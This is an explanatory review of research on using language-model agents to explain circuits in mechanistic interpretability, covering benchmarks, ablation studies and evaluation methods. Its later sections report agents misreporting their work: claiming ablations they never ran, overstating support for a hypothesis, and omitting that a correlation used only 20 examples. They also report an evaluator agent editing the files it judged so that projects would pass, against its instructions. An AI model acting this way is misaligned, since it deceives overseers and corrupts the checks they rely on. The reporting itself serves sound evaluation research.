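*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026) introduces AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark built from 84 of the InterpBench models. The agent receives the circuit's location and some example inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. It must give each of the 163 components one of five role tags and a one-sentence description of its role, and say what the whole circuit does.

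The agent HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain) handles one component at a time. It writes and runs code to observe the component, then proposes a role for it. Before running the intervention, it writes a test plan that states the expected result. Under its instructions, an ambiguous result counts as a refutation, and it can try up to three hypotheses per component.

In the fraction task, HyVE observed that the first MLP's outputs for "x" and for other tokens were about 2.65 apart, while its outputs for the other tokens were at most 0.07 apart. It proposed that the MLP detects "x". Swapping the MLP's output between "x" and another token changed the model's answer by 97% to 99% of the expected amount, depending on the direction of the swap.

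HyVE did less well on the attention head in the same circuit. It correctly described the head as computing the running fraction, but added that the head attends mainly to "x" tokens, when it attends equally to all positions so far. One test plan was to replace the head's output with an average and see whether the answers got worse, which they would under either description. Forcing the head's attention to be uniform would have distinguished between the two descriptions, because it should change nothing if the attention is already uniform.

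The table shows HyVE's results with four language models. Two judge models scored the descriptions, and the lower score counted. The last two rows show people's average ratings for a sample of 17 components.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role descriptions | 46% | 58% | 59% | 25% |
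| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code runs without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Hypothesis follows from observations (0–2) | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Plan tests the hypothesis (0–2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because three of the five tags apply only to MLPs and the other two only to attention heads. Always choosing the most common tag for each component type would be right 64% of the time, close to Qwen's score. The descriptions are harder to guess, and even the best model scored only 59% on them.

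The agents had less trouble proposing hypotheses than planning and coding the tests. With each of the three commercial models, 16 of the 17 hypotheses followed fully from the observations. GPT-5.4 wrote the best test plans, but nearly half of its code runs failed. Claude's plans often tested only part of the hypothesis, though its code usually ran. Many of the coding errors were simple, such as mismatched array shapes or positions off by one because of the start-of-text token. Better coding models should make fewer of these mistakes, but weak test plans may be harder to fix.

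### Right answers without a test

Khan and colleagues measured how much the tests helped by removing the validation stage and passing HyVE's first hypothesis straight to the final description. Task accuracy fell from 83% to 69% with Gemini, from 75% to 65% with Claude, from 63% to 60% with GPT-5.4 and from 25% to 24% with Qwen. Most correct task descriptions therefore didn't depend on a causal test.

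A comparison with Claude Code, a general coding agent, supports this. Khan and colleagues gave it 31 of the circuits and the same information as HyVE, but no prescribed steps. With the same Claude model, both agents described the task correctly in 76.7% of cases. But Claude Code ran a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. HyVE did better on role tags and descriptions, which are harder to infer from the examples.

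A benchmark that scores only an agent's final answer gives a lucky guess the same score as a tested explanation. That is tolerable when there is an answer key, but there is none for an ordinary language model, so the test is the only evidence that the explanation is right.

### A circuit in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. They chose ten components, including four that appear to carry the answer when read with the logit lens but have little or no effect when removed. The logit lens converts an activation directly into token scores, much as VocabProj does for a direction. By this measure, the MLP in layer 31 had the strongest answer signal of any single MLP, yet removing it lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99%. Three people rated each description against reference roles that the researchers had worked out through their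 own interventions.

| Model running HyVE | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini's descriptions were the best on the benchmark and by far the worst here, because it often mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models, but the reversal is a reason not to choose an agent by its score on small synthetic circuits, which contain fewer of these misleading correlations.

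Claude's work on one head shows what the loop can add. The head attends mostly to the third number, so Claude first proposed that it was the main carrier of that number to the final token. An explainer that saw only attention patterns would probably have stopped there. Removing the head had no effect on accuracy, so Claude rejected the idea. It then proposed that the head was a backup and confirmed this by removing it together with the two stronger heads that carry the third number. In the researchers' own tests, removing those two heads reduced accuracy to 41%, and removing the backup as well reduced it to 12%.

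### Replicating published circuits

Another way to grade an agent is to check whether it reaches the same conclusions as published research. In March 2026 Haklay and colleagues tested this approach on six circuits that people had already analysed, in models from GPT-2 small to LLaMA-7B. Their agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, could inspect attention patterns, apply the logit lens and patch components, and it made an average of 14 tool calls per component. A second step grouped the components by function. GPT-5 then matched each of the agent's explanations to the closest published description.

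They compared the agent with a one-shot baseline, in which the same model received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one go. The two did about equally well. Either the agent's own experiments added little, or the score didn't capture what they added. Some evidence supports the second possibility. For example, the agent tested a name mover head on new prompts and reported that the head responds to people's names but not to company names. If correct, this finding narrows the published account, but the score only measures agreement with that account.

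Some of the published labels were also doubtful. Earlier research had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, but on 150 samples of general text it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. This shows that the label has a narrow scope but doesn't refute it, because it came from the indirect object identification (IOI) task. In an entity-tracking circuit, researchers had labelled 40 heads as "value fetchers", which should attend to the object in the box that the prompt asks about. Only 12 of them attended most to that object in more than half of 500 examples. An agent could therefore lose marks for describing the other 28 heads accurately.

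### Testing for memory

An agent may also have memorised the published answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit, with no experiments run, it listed the heads by layer and number, with their roles. The judge, GPT-5, also recalled much of the circuit. Claude didn't recognise the entity-tracking circuit, but it still guessed an algorithm much like the published one. Since researchers have studied only a few such tasks, a model trained on the literature can often guess what kind of head to expect.

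To find out whether Claude relied on memory, they added noise to its experimental results:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The agent sees the real results when α is 0 and only shuffled results when α is 1. If it were answering from memory, noise should hardly affect its performance. Performance on IOI changed little at moderate noise levels but fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, for both the agent and the one-shot baseline, so memory alone can't explain their scores.

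The flat part of the curve is ambiguous because good scores there could come from memory or from the data. Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on the right name. With α at 0.7, that name keeps 27%, while 63% goes to a random token. If the shuffling differs from prompt to prompt, the 63% moves around while the 27% stays on the right name, so a careful reader of ten prompts could still find the pattern. Renumbering the heads before the agent sees them would be a more direct test, because an agent that relied on memory would then describe the wrong head.

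### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no published labels. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The researchers swap the weights that determine which tokens a head attends to, and separately those that determine what it copies. For each swap, they take the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's normal and altered predictions. They average the two values to get the distance between the heads.

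A good grouping puts heads close to others in their group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this for each head as

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the head's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.20 and b is 0.25, the score is 0.2. The maximum is 1, and a negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the averages for five of the circuits.

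| Circuit | Published groups | Agent | One-shot | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Coloured objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Entity tracking | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.24 |

The agent's groups beat random ones on every circuit but were usually worse than the published ones. On four of the five circuits, higher-scoring groupings also agreed better with the published groups. The score can therefore help to choose among an agent's runs, which varied a lot in their results.

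However, even the published groups score far below 1. Either they are poor groups or swapping is an imperfect test of shared function. Two heads in different layers might do the same job but read their input along different directions, so neither would work in the other's place. The score also doesn't depend on the descriptions, so an agent that grouped the heads correctly would not be penalized for misdescribing every group.

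### How to evaluate an agent

An agent can't recall unpublished or newly made synthetic circuits from its training data, but this protection is temporary. The InterpBench models and their programs are public, so later language models may learn them in training. New ones are easy to make, since GPT-4 wrote some of the programs in InterpBench and most of its models took one to eight hours to train on a single graphics card.

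It is harder to give an agent credit for good experiments. Khan and colleagues had two people rate 110 component analyses and 62 task descriptions that HyVE produced with GPT-5.4 and Claude. The raters' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.80 for role descriptions and 0.96 for task descriptions, but only 0.46 for whether a plan properly tested its hypothesis. Compiled models could provide a more objective measure. Researchers could compile a second program in which a rival hypothesis is true, run the agent's test on both models, and give credit only if the results differ.

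An agent should record its predictions before running an experiment, as in a preregistered trial. HyVE writes down the expected result first, but the same model then judges whether the outcome matches it. A separate judge could compare the two, provided it also checks that the code carried out the plan. In a 2025 talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago described agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code showed they had not.

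In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent, MechEvalAgent, to catch such problems. It compares the plan with the code, reruns the experiments without access to the original report, and tests whether the findings hold on new models or data. They tested it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 by a research agent and 10 by people. In one project, the research agent concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although the circuit it had found retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another, it reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72.

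Human reviewers found 87 problems in the 30 projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. Its verdicts agreed with the reviewers' more than 80% of the time, but agreement fell to about 45% for versions that couldn't run the code. This is good evidence that reading a report isn't enough to evaluate a project. The count of 51 is less certain, because a single reviewer checked each project, and a problem counted if MechEvalAgent reported it in any of three runs.

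The judges need checking too. Khan and colleagues measured agreement between their judge models and people, and found a kappa of 0.75 for role descriptions and 0.86 for task descriptions, which is high enough to trust the models on those scores. Kappa for test plans was only 0.48, so they left that score out of the benchmark. More seriously, in early runs MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was evaluating so that a project would pass, even though its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues had to restrict its file access and track every change.
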